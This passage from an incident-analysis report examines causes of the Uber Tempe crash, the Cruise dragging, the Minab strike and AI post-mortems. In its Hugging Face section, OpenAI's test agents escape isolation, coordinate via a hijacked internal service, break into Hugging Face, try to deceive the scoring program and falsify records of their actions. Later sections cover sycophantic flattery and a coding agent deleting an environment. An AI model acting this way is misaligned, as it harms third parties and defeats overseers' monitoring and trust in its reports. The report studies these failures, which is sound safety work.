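The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and a typical goal for its type. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was to continue along the lane. An "other" object had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary. Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's past positions. It therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, each either stationary or moving along a lane.

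The NTSB gives two slightly different explanations for the missing label. One is that the system never classified her as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk. The other is that the software could recognise pedestrians but did not assign them the goal of crossing between junctions, though it might still have predicted a crossing from her movement if the right label had persisted. The second explanation is more detailed and fits the description of the design better. Under that explanation, the wrong label was an ordinary perception error that the rules about goals and past positions made much worse.

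The braking rules took effect 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers defined an emergency as any situation that called for braking harder than 0.71 g, or for a faster build-up of braking than a set limit. In an emergency, the software withheld braking for one second so that it could check that the hazard was real or the operator could take over, but it did not alert the operator during that second. Uber said it added the delay because false alarms could have caused violent manoeuvres. If the danger remained after the delay, the software braked to its limit only if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gently, as it did in Tempe.

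Removing the one-second delay alone would have made little difference, because the software was also programmed not to brake hard if doing so would only soften the impact. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that, with both rules removed, immediate braking about 73 feet from the point of impact would have lowered the impact speed from 39 mph to between 31 and 35 mph. The car would not have slowed more mainly because of a limit on how fast braking could build up. After the crash, Uber removed both rules and quadrupled that limit. With those settings, the same calculation gives an impact speed of about 23 mph.

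### The defences Uber had removed

The Volvo came from the factory with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber set these to switch off whenever its own system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the car's brake module had no way to prioritize between two sets of commands.

Volvo simulated the crash with its system on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. Volvo rated the pedestrian function only up to 43 mph, about the car's speed when the brakes would have come on. But Thatcham Research, a British test centre, restaged the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard car of the same model either stopped in time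 or slowed considerably. Together, these results are good evidence that the factory brakes would have helped. The technical conflict was solvable, since Uber changed its radars' frequency after the crash and has run both systems since testing resumed in December 2018.

Until the autumn of 2017, two people rode in each Uber test car. One watched the road and the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that simplified the recording and gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Other developers, including General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019). The NTSB thought a second person could help watch the road and remind the driver of her duties. It is uncertain how much the second person helped watch the road, because that person was often looking at a laptop. It seems more likely that the second person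 kept the driver attentive, since few people would watch television beside a colleague who could report them.

The operator in Tempe was alone, and her phone streamed a television show throughout the trip. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put the phone. She looked down six seconds before impact and up about one second before it. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet, but its logs contained no input from her at that time.

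Uber had banned phone use and pointed a camera at the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had watched hers. She had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

Each decision had its own justification (false alarms, radar interference and a simpler tablet). But the braking rules assumed an attentive operator, and the other two changes removed the protections that might have compensated for an inattentive one. Uber's unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager, so noticing this was nobody's full-time job. The head of operations was responsible for safety management but had no experience in it.

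### How the Safety Board ranked the causes

The NTSB said the probable cause was "the failure of the vehicle operator to monitor the driving environment" because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's failings as contributing factors: poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of adequate measures against automation complacency, which is the decline in a supervisor's attention when an automated system nearly always works. The NTSB called Uber's failings "all a consequence of its inadequate safety culture". The last factors it listed were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

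There is a case for ranking the active failure ahead of the latent factors, as this list does. The operator knew the rule about phones, and the NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend before the crash site. Visibility was probably adequate. A police officer who drove the same car at night at 5 mph towards a colleague with a bicycle saw her from 637 feet away, although he knew she was there.

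The same document also contains an argument against the ranking. The NTSB calls the operator's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency" and says people are very poor at watching for failures in automated systems. If the effect is typical, the designers should have expected it. The NTSB seems to have drawn this conclusion, because its six recommendations are for safety plans, official review of those plans and a safety management system at Uber, and none is about punishing or selecting operators.

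Complacency is a disputable explanation. The operator had put the phone in place before the drive began, and the show was already streaming when the car reached a public road. This looks more like a planned violation than a gradual loss of attention, though 73 earlier trips on the same route may have made it seem harmless. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule and dismissed nine of them. It kept records only of checks that found an infraction, so nobody can calculate how common the habit was. Later experiments provide better evidence on complacency than this single case.

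In a concurring statement, NTSB vice chairman Bruce Landsberg also applied the term to the company. He thought Uber had dropped the second person because everything was going so well. Barkett and colleagues' "false assurance from prior success" describes the same mechanism.

| Finding | Classification | What is open to dispute |
|---|---|---|
| The operator looks at her phone | Active failure and failed defence | Complacency or a planned violation |
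| The software never predicts the crossing | Active failure | No component broke, so some would call it a design limitation |
| The software discards past positions and has no goal for crossing between junctions | Latent factor | Little |
| The braking rules | Latent factor | How much the delay itself mattered |
| The factory brakes are off | Latent factor (a removed defence) | The size of the benefit |
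| One person in the car instead of two | Latent factor (a removed defence) | Whether a second person would have noticed |
| Supervisors rarely check the video | Latent factor and failed defence | Whether more checks would have caught this operator |
| No safety plan or safety manager | Latent factor | The link to this crash is indirect |
| Herzberg crosses outside a crosswalk | Local trigger | The part drugs played |
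| Arizona requires no application for tests with an operator in the car | Latent factor | Whether a review would have changed Uber's plans |

The findings about design are the most secure. Those about the organisation depend more on judgement, and one of them illustrates Young and colleagues' complaint that investigators who look for latent conditions always find some. The NTSB cites Uber's erratic drug testing as evidence of a poor safety culture. Neglect of the testing policy may reflect the company's safety culture, but it did not contribute to this death, because the NTSB also concluded that the operator was not impaired.

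The median strip beside the crash site had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath leading to the road, along with signs that forbade crossing there. The city later replaced the bricks with rocks. The NTSB described the brickwork but did not include it among the causes, though an investigator could reasonably have called it a latent factor.

### The Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review the events and the company's dealings with regulators and the media, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. Neither review's scope included safety engineering. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) uses their material to reconstruct the accident from a safety engineer's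 point of view.

The pedestrian had stepped into the crosswalk against the signal. The robotaxi accelerated from 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was in its lane because a machine learning model predicted that she would be out of the way in time. She left the lane in time but stopped in the next one, where a human driver hit her and fled. The impact threw her in front of the robotaxi, which had lost track of her and struck her at 18.6 mph.

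The robotaxi stopped with the woman underneath. Its software wrongly registered a side impact, and a twentieth of a second later the car started moving again to pull over. It might have continued for up to 100 feet, but her body made a wheel spin, and the software responded by gradually stopping the car.

Several design assumptions made these errors possible:

- The software did not consider that two other road users might collide. It was tracking both the woman and the other car, and almost two seconds before they collided its own predicted paths for them were consistent with a collision.
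- After a side impact, the car was to leave the traffic lane and reach a "minimal risk condition", an industry term for a stable stop. The term does not guarantee that the risk is actually minimal.
- The car could move again without waiting for a human. It did request help from the remote staff in Arizona, but by the time they were connected it was already pulling over.
- The software apparently had no training images of legs protruding from under the car. One of its cameras could see hers throughout.

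Koopman (2024) suggests in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* that Cruise may have chosen the pull-over rule because of complaints about robotaxis blocking the streets. That would be a clear case of outside pressure creating a latent factor, but the investigators' published material does not confirm this motive.

Exponent found no hardware or software fault, so the accident resembles those Leveson describes, in which every part does what its designers specified. The parts still produced wrong results. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three from Exponent's report, about where the woman was, which side of the car hit her, and where the car itself was.

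Press summaries of the investigations need careful reading. Fox Business reported that, according to Exponent, the robotaxi could not have predicted the accident. But Koopman quotes Exponent as calling the car's "lack of anticipation" that the pedestrian would return to its lane a contributing factor. Both statements can be true if the first means only that the software, as Cruise had designed it, could not have predicted the accident. Luu, a blogger, read five news stories about the Quinn Emanuel report and then skimmed the report itself. He suspected that four of the stories were written by people who had not read it.

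Quinn Emanuel wrote that the accident would not have happened without the driver who hit the woman first. This is correct, but under Hopkins's stop rule the more useful cause is the restart. Cruise could do nothing about the other driver, but it could have required a remote worker's approval before a car moved again after hitting someone. It is less clear whether the robotaxi could have avoided the first impact. It would have missed the woman if it had braked the instant she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before contact, but Koopman accepts that a real system may need some reaction time.

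Cruise's conduct after the accident cannot have caused the injuries, so it is a separate matter. By 3:45 the next morning, at least 100 employees had learned of the dragging from an internal message. Cruise showed reporters a video that ended before the dragging. State and local officials got the full video, but nobody from Cruise pointed out the dragging, and some officials apparently missed it, possibly because of a poor internet connection. Cruise also left it out of its first two reports to the federal road safety agency. According to Koopman, California's Department of Motor Vehicles eventually realised that the dragging had occurred and began reviewing the full video on 13 October. The department suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October.

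Cruise's silence was an active failure with respect to regulators' ability to protect the public. It was also a latent factor in any accident that might have followed, because the company kept its fleet on the road for days while the state did not yet know about a dangerous behaviour. Quinn Emanuel attributed the company's conduct to poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reported that the chief executive resigned and Cruise dismissed nine executives. Koopman argues that new managers were not enough and that the technology and operating procedures also needed fundamental changes, which seems right given the pull-over rule.

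### The school in Minab

There is no comparable public document on the US missile strike on the school in Minab. Even the reported number of dead varies, from 157 in a United Nations mission's count to at least 168 in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026).

American forces used Maven in the wider campaign. Maven is a Palantir system that combines intelligence from many sources and ranks possible targets, and Military Times reported that it incorporated Anthropic's Claude model. The US commander said that AI helped his staff process information while humans made the final decisions. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that nothing reported so far establishes that AI independently decided to attack the school. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, but EconoTimes'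 *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) described AI's role as unresolved on 23 October, when the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry.

Anonymous officials who spoke to Bloomberg about the inquiry described further latent factors. According to The New Indian Express, an analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* also reports cuts to the staff who work on protecting civilians and less time for finalising targets. Some personnel reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying such deficiencies, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. It later built tools to flag inconsistencies.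 If these accounts are accurate, staff were relying on a check that did not exist. For now, they are second-hand reports of an unpublished document and much weaker evidence than the other two cases offer.

### Access to evidence and the limits of one case

The NTSB, which has a mandate from Congress, made Uber, Volvo and Arizona's transport department parties to its investigation. Uber supplied a replay of the sensor data, the video from inside the car and its disciplinary records. The police obtained the streaming records from the content providers. Without the video and the tablet's logs, investigators would have had only the operator's claim that she had been doing her job. Most of the technical evidence still came from companies with a stake in the outcome, but investigators compared the speeds in Uber's data with those in Volvo's recorders, and the two matched.

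Cruise gave Quinn Emanuel and Exponent access to its internal messages, which is how the public knows that Cruise staff felt they had "dodged a bullet" when regulators did not ask about the dragging. But Cruise was paying for the work, and the public version redacts some details, including the direction in which the woman was walking when the first car hit her. Publication was also partly due to official pressure. According to a Cruise filing, a California administrative law judge had directed the company to attach the Quinn Emanuel report to a settlement motion.

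Even with complete access, investigators of one crash cannot tell how often the same conditions occur without causing harm. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. Operators said they routinely met people crossing between junctions, so the software must often have faced the situation it mishandled in the crash. The NTSB counted 37 crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in autonomous mode over the previous 18 months, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. It did not report how many times an operator had braked after the software misjudged a pedestrian, which would show how much protection an attentive operator gave.

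The NTSB also named driver inattention and overreliance on automation in the probable causes of two crashes involving partially automated cars, in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018. These crashes make it less likely that the Tempe operator was a special case, but three crashes can't show how often such lapses occur.

Investigators cannot tell from a single accident how much each cause contributed. Before resuming self-driving tests after the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car, re-enabled the factory automatic braking system, rewrote the prediction and braking rules, installed a camera that detects when the operator looks away from the road, and created a safety department. It also limited its cars to 25 mph on a one-mile loop. Any improvement in its safety record could have come from any of these changes, or just from driving less and more slowly.

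Engineers can partly get round this problem with software by running a new version on an old accident. Uber simulated the Tempe crash with its September 2018 software, which recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The engineers knew about the crash when they wrote that version, so the result does not show how it would handle an accident nobody had foreseen. The simulation does support the finding that this death would not have happened without the old prediction rules, but there is no similar test of whether having a safety manager would have prevented it.

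## Developers' own post-mortems

Investigators with a mandate from Congress examine few machine learning failures, so the public usually has to rely on the company that built the system, which holds the logs and decides what to publish. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* of August 2026, one of the most detailed of these accounts, describes a break-in that the company's AI agents had carried out a month earlier.

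In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model trained to be persistent. The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a particular weakness, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they got out of their test environment and used an internal software service as a message board. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and copied four private code repositories and some other private data.

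OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that study dangerous behaviour in AI systems, to examine what the agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and roughly 700 in the attack.

### Warnings between May and July

OpenAI published only a few sentences about what its staff knew at each stage.

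| Date (2026) | What OpenAI's staff saw or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to an ExploitGym run and identify the message board. On-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After agents overload the internal service, responders find an administrator-level compromise. They take the service offline, revoke the agents' credentials and rebuild it |
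| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests restart |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, which announced a break-in the day before, to ask whether OpenAI's data is affected |
| 19 July | A new alert leads staff to begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | Staff connect the agents with the break-in at Hugging Face |

The break-in at Hugging Face was a silent failure for OpenAI, one that triggers no alarm and is discovered late or by outsiders. OpenAI learned of its role nine days after the agents first got in and four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in publicly. The alert of 19 July was about an attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems, which OpenAI says was not part of the chain that led to Hugging Face. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's systems, Hugging Face might have been the first to work out who was responsible, because its investigators had already found the address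 of OpenAI's internal service.

The earlier warnings reached people who recognised what they saw. The team in late May and the responders on 27 June had both seen the message board, but the leaders of the 5 July response did not know it existed. According to OpenAI, such behaviour does not fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incident, so the people who could have interpreted it were in different teams. This is close to what Barkett and colleagues call structural secrecy.

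OpenAI does not say what the May team did with its observation, and press coverage has been too confident about what happened next. According to the summary of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI saw the models escape in late May and let the evaluation run. In OpenAI's own chronology, the advice to let a run continue came a month later, from other people and about a different run.

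The leaders were unaware of the message board on 5 July, so they saw an ordinary security breach and handled it competently. Staff closed the route that the agents had used, restricted what agents could request from the service, and told the service's manufacturer about the flaw. They then restarted the tests with the same tasks and the same models. The runs that Wijk and colleagues examined began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents reached the internet again by a different route about three hours later. This closely fits Reason's remark that active failures are like mosquitoes, which can be swatted one by one but keep coming.

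### Conditions in the test and in training

OpenAI's models had never solved 198 (22%) of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss a given unsolved task as a solved one.

Many of the 198 probably have no solution. According to Wijk and colleagues, the benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs, by accident, cannot be exploited through the intended weakness. That is more than 22%, perhaps because OpenAI's scoring program checked only whether the flag was right, so a model could get credit for an impossible task by reaching the flag some other way.

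The 93% alone does not show that unsolvable tasks caused the misbehaviour, because an agent that solves its task quickly has less time to find a message board, and OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning allowances were more likely to take part. But the agents' written reasoning also suggests that unsolvable tasks were a cause. The agent that founded the main board posted its first request for help after concluding that its own task was impossible.

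Training had prepared the agents badly for this situation. In one exercise, OpenAI asked an agent to rebuild a software library without access to the original. The agent found a way to the original, copied it, and received a high reward. OpenAI later searched the records of a training run that contributed to the research model and found that forbidden probing of the surrounding systems had become more frequent as training went on. OpenAI says only that this "may have contributed" to what the model did in July. That caution seems fair, since nobody has trained the same model without the rewarded shortcuts for comparison.

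Some training tasks were also impossible by accident. On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet from linked files it could not open, and it tried to break into the internal service to reach them. Four days later another agent left the first message on that service, asking whether anyone had a missing file. The research model was in training while agents were using the service as an improvised message board. The agents' behaviour in May was therefore an active failure at the time and a latent factor by July, because training had built it into the model. Staff erased the messages when they rebuilt the service, but the model had already learned that such messages could be useful.

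For the test, OpenAI had also switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests, because it wanted to find out how well the models could hack. The agents ran without the standing instructions and the automated reviewer that OpenAI uses in its products.

OpenAI also did not run its automated monitors on these tests, which is harder to explain. The monitors read a model's written reasoning and flag signs of misconduct, and one that only alerts staff would not have interfered with the measurement. The stated reason is that OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on employees' use of coding agents and on many of its training runs.

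OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. It also found that the product's instructions and surrounding software can make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. Both results are plausible, but OpenAI obtained them after the incident. It had used its knowledge of the incident to make its monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour, so that estimate has the same weakness as Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, which used software written afterwards. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and nobody did on 27 June.

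The internal service was a source of common-cause failure. OpenAI relied on it to give agents the software packages they needed without exposing the agents to the internet, and all the agents in many workloads used it with the same credentials. The agents' separation from one another and their separation from the outside world therefore both depended on this one service. OpenAI now requires independent controls at separate layers, so that compromising one service is no longer enough to defeat both defences.

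### Was the on-call decision an active failure?

OpenAI's account describes an alert about hacking on 27 June, during a hacking test. Such an alert is ambiguous, and anyone on call for these tests must get used to false alarms. In this case, however, the responders had also found two things that were not part of the test: supposedly isolated agents were exchanging messages, and they were using a shared service to reach other parts of the network.

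For the June run, the advice was an active failure because it came from people working directly with the system and had an immediate effect. Agents kept administrator-level control of the service for eight more days, until the outage prompted a closer look.

The advice is less closely connected to the break-in at Hugging Face. The agents that carried it out came from runs that OpenAI launched ten days later, on a rebuilt service. Stopping the June run would have helped only if the interruption had led someone to ask why isolated agents were communicating, and to connect the answer with what another team had seen in May. The advice was therefore one of several missed opportunities, and the conditions that led to it were still present on 5 July, when different people missed the next one.

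OpenAI's remedies suggest that it sees the advice in much the same way. It plans to define which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve its restart. For the most severe alerts, responders should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Staff apparently needed a reason to stop the run on 27 June, whereas under the new rule they would need a reason to let it continue. Engineers at Morton Thiokol faced the same question about the burden of proof on the eve of the *Challenger* launch.

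A change of rules does not prove that the people on call acted reasonably under the old ones. To judge that, readers would need to know what the responders told them, whether they had heard about the observation in May, and whether they had the authority to stop the run, none of which OpenAI discloses. OpenAI writes that staff "advised" that a stop was not required, so someone else may have made the decision.

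OpenAI's account does not mention pressure to meet release dates, which may have influenced the decision. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026), in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, report that two employees had emailed top executives months earlier, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring new models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible to keep to the release dates. *The New York Times*, which published the story, had seen messages setting out the employees' concerns. The employees, who spoke anonymously, said that no new protections followed.

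If the story is right, two people identified a latent factor, poor monitoring during tests, before the accident, and such evidence is rare. OpenAI's later analysis indicates that better monitoring would have raised the alarm in time. The claim about deadlines is less certain, because nobody has shown that the staff on call in June felt pressure from release dates, and the model that did most of the damage was never meant for release.

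In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, Marcus (2026) concluded that OpenAI should replace its management. Wreathall's change of wording from "latent failures" to "latent conditions" might have discouraged this upstream search for a culprit. Still, executives who reject a specific warning have a weaker defence than a manager whose reasonable choice goes wrong years later.

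| Finding | Classification | What is open to dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Agents break into Hugging Face | Active failure | Little |
| Tasks with no available solution | Latent factor | How many are impossible and how many merely hard |
| Training rewards shortcuts | Latent factor | How much it contributed |
| Product safeguards are off | Latent factor (removed defences) | Whether the test could have kept some of them |
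| No monitoring of written reasoning | Latent factor (missing defence) | Whether staff would have acted on an alert |
| The May observation does not reach the leaders of the July response | Latent factor | What the team reported, and to whom |
| Advice on 27 June to let the run continue | Active failure for that run, mainly a symptom for the break-in | Who had the authority to stop it |
| Restart on 7 July | Active failure | Whether the leaders could have found out about the message board |
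| Unclear rules for escalation | Latent factor | Little |
| Pressure to keep release dates | Alleged latent factor | Whether it affected anyone on call |

The restart probably deserves more attention than the on-call advice, since it launched the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Leaders also had more time and evidence for this decision than for any other. Journalists have written less about it, perhaps because a person declining to press a stop button is a simpler story.

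OpenAI published two texts on the same day that judge these weeks slightly differently. The technical document says that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter post for general readers, says that they "should have", which admits a fault rather than only a possibility, and that weaknesses in escalation contributed to the incident. Both texts add that this is clear with the benefit of hindsight. That is true of the signals from May but less obviously true of the alert in June, because the responders partly understood its meaning at the time.

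### What METR and Redwood could examine

Three people from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment, although OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main board.

News coverage, including *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), gives the period under review as 7 to 13 July, as does a later summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators. According to the full text, however, OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The investigators saw only one transcript from before staff wiped the message board.

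The choice of questions restricted the review more than the dates did. The alert of 27 June and the response of 5 July both fall within the official period, but the review's scope did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. It also excluded the origins of the behaviour in training, the team's observation in May, and the attack on OpenAI's systems that continued until 19 July. An independent party has examined the first two findings in the table above in some depth, but OpenAI is the only source for most of the others.

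OpenAI also asked for one question that METR had not proposed, on whether the nature of the benchmark had contributed. The question was sensible, and the answer was yes, but asking it was also convenient for OpenAI because other people had built the benchmark.

The review corrected OpenAI's account of the active failure. OpenAI's technical document describes the agents as trying to steal solutions from Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues found that they attacked it mainly to find out how the scoring worked, so that they could deceive the scoring program. The agents had worked out how to produce correct flags within hours of setting up the board. They did not submit them and stop, because they believed that the program would also check how they had obtained the flags. OpenAI's version of the test contained no such check, so the agents could have had full marks on the first evening, and OpenAI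 would have recorded high but meaningless scores.

OpenAI plans to reward agents that report a broken task, ask for clarification or stop safely. This addresses the motive more directly than better protection for the answers, which would not have helped because the agents already had them.

The investigators acknowledge that they could not run the research model themselves. There was far too much text to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them. In at least 7% of the transcripts, an agent had falsified the record of its own actions, though every case they found was a small and obvious trial.

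OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' text. They state that, except where they note otherwise, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. More unusually, they admit that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their substantive claims. The NTSB did not have this concern when it investigated Uber, because it did not depend on a company's invitation.

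### Shorter accounts from other failures

OpenAI had published a more self-critical post-mortem a year earlier. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, posted on 2 May 2025, explained that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery.

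Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the launch that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the company's launch checks did not include a test for flattery, its other test results looked good, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI launched the update and later called this "the wrong call". The launch was the active failure, and the missing test and the new training signal were latent factors. As in June 2026, people noticed something that the organisation had no agreed way of acting on. OpenAI promised to treat such concerns as grounds for blocking a launch, but that promise did not cover the 2026 research model, which was not being prepared for public release.

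Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, identifies three overlapping infrastructure faults as the cause of several weeks of user complaints that its Claude models were giving worse answers. Some users had suspected that Anthropic was quietly lowering the models' quality to save money, which the company denied. One fault sent some requests to servers set up for a different purpose, and in its worst hour it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Each fault produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints looked contradictory, and nobody outside Anthropic could have separated the three.

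Anthropic was also open about why its defences failed. Its standard evaluations did not capture what users were noticing, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations in which the faults appeared. The privacy rules are a good example of a latent factor that nobody should simply remove. The account is almost entirely technical. It does not discuss staffing or workload, so a reader cannot tell whether they had no influence or whether Anthropic considered them private.

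Other companies have attributed failures to an individual. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone, whom it did not name, had changed Grok's standing instructions without authorisation and bypassed the review process for such changes. Three months earlier, a senior xAI engineer had likewise blamed an employee for an instruction that told Grok to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk, the company's owner, or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Because this happened twice in about three months, who made the changes matters less than the fact that one person could make them. xAI implicitly acknowledged this by promising a review that employees could not bypass, a round-the-clock monitoring team, and publication of the instructions.

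The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that Kiro, an Amazon coding agent, had caused a 13-hour interruption to a cloud service in December 2025 by deleting and recreating the environment it was working on. Amazon disputed the emphasis on the agent, attributing the interruption to user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and said the same thing could have happened with any tool. Both accounts can be accurate. The deletion was the active failure and the excessive permission was the latent factor, as with the hypothetical hospital agent that could alter records it had no need to alter. The term "user error" suggests a momentary slip by one person, but Amazon reportedly responded with an organisational change, requiring a colleague to review access to live systems.

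Meta reportedly attributed a breach during one of its own AI tests in 2026 to a contractor's misconfiguration. Frenkel and colleagues list Meta, Google and Anthropic among the companies whose models escaped from test environments and attacked other systems. A contractor's mistake may well have been the immediate cause of Meta's breach, but an explanation that stops there leaves out Meta's own responsibility for choosing the contractor, instructing it and checking its work.

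These post-mortems end where they do because of the stop rule, the criterion for when to stop looking for further causes. A company writing about itself tends to stop at causes that it can fix easily or that lie with someone else. Exceptions are therefore informative, such as OpenAI's statement that its 2025 launch decision was wrong, which brought the company no obvious benefit.

### What insiders know and what they leave out

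The same reasoning applies to the account of the Hugging Face incident. Nobody outside OpenAI could have discovered the observation in late May, the advice on 27 June or the 198 unsolved tasks. All three are embarrassing to the company, which makes them more credible, though a company that expects leaks and government inquiries may prefer to disclose such facts itself.

OpenAI's omissions are harder to assess, because most have a possible innocent explanation. The company called its document technical, which may explain why its plans for better incident response take up less than two of nearly forty pages. To protect its intellectual property, it limited the investigators to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning and withheld figures on the scale of the tests. Forlini noticed that it had not published the instructions it gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues partly fill that gap,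 reporting that OpenAI told each agent to use only the intended weakness and warned that other approaches would fail. Forlini also found OpenAI's account less technical than that of Hugging Face, which had included code and evidence from its own systems but, as the victim of the break-in, had less to lose by being specific.

OpenAI also hired outside counsel, and it hired experts, including the security company CrowdStrike, to assist counsel. In the United States, this arrangement can help keep the experts' findings confidential. In July, Fortune (2026) quoted a spokesperson promising a thorough review with oversight from OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. That committee is part of the board of OpenAI's own foundation, so it is hardly independent of the company, though it can be independent of the managers.

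David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI for more than three years and left in protest, argued in an essay for *The Atlantic* that the company deals with safety problems only after they appear. He recommends the redundancy and planning used in aviation and nuclear engineering, according to a summary in Tom's Hardware, *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. The pattern of repairs in early July is consistent with his view. However, his general judgement is weaker evidence about this incident than the emails about monitoring, because he could have made it just as easily if the agents had never escaped.

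In early October, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the investigation of the incident, and that Korbak had been METR's technical contact. Korbak says the company told him, though not in writing, that it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI says it found a pattern of violations of its rules on handling information, and it has not linked the dismissals to METR or to the incident. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

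Whatever the reason, the dismissals may affect later post-mortems. These accounts depend on employees being willing to record that they saw something in May, or that they advised against stopping a run in June. The three wrote in a joint letter that current staff are now afraid to speak up. They are hardly neutral, but even a few frightened employees could leave the next account without its most useful information.

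OpenAI says it is still reviewing how its staff detected and responded to the early signs. It has not yet said publicly what the team in May reported and to whom, who could have stopped the run on 27 June, or what the people who approved the restart on 7 July had been told.

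## Incident databases and outage records

Incident collections cover hundreds or thousands of failures, while a post-mortem covers only one, but they give far less detail on each, and the people who compile them were often not involved. The editors of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms involving AI, work mainly from news reports. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gathers reports about medical devices, mostly from manufacturers, and large technology companies keep records of their own outages. All of these sources are better evidence of which errors occur than of what led to them.

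### Inferring causes from news reports

Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, tried to identify the technical causes of incidents in the AI Incident Database. Their annotators, AI researchers and engineers, first label the system's purpose, such as translation, which news reports usually state. They then use earlier incidents involving systems with the same purpose, along with their own expertise, to infer how the system probably worked and what probably went wrong. They mark each label "known" if they are nearly certain of it, or "potential" if they have only above-average confidence.

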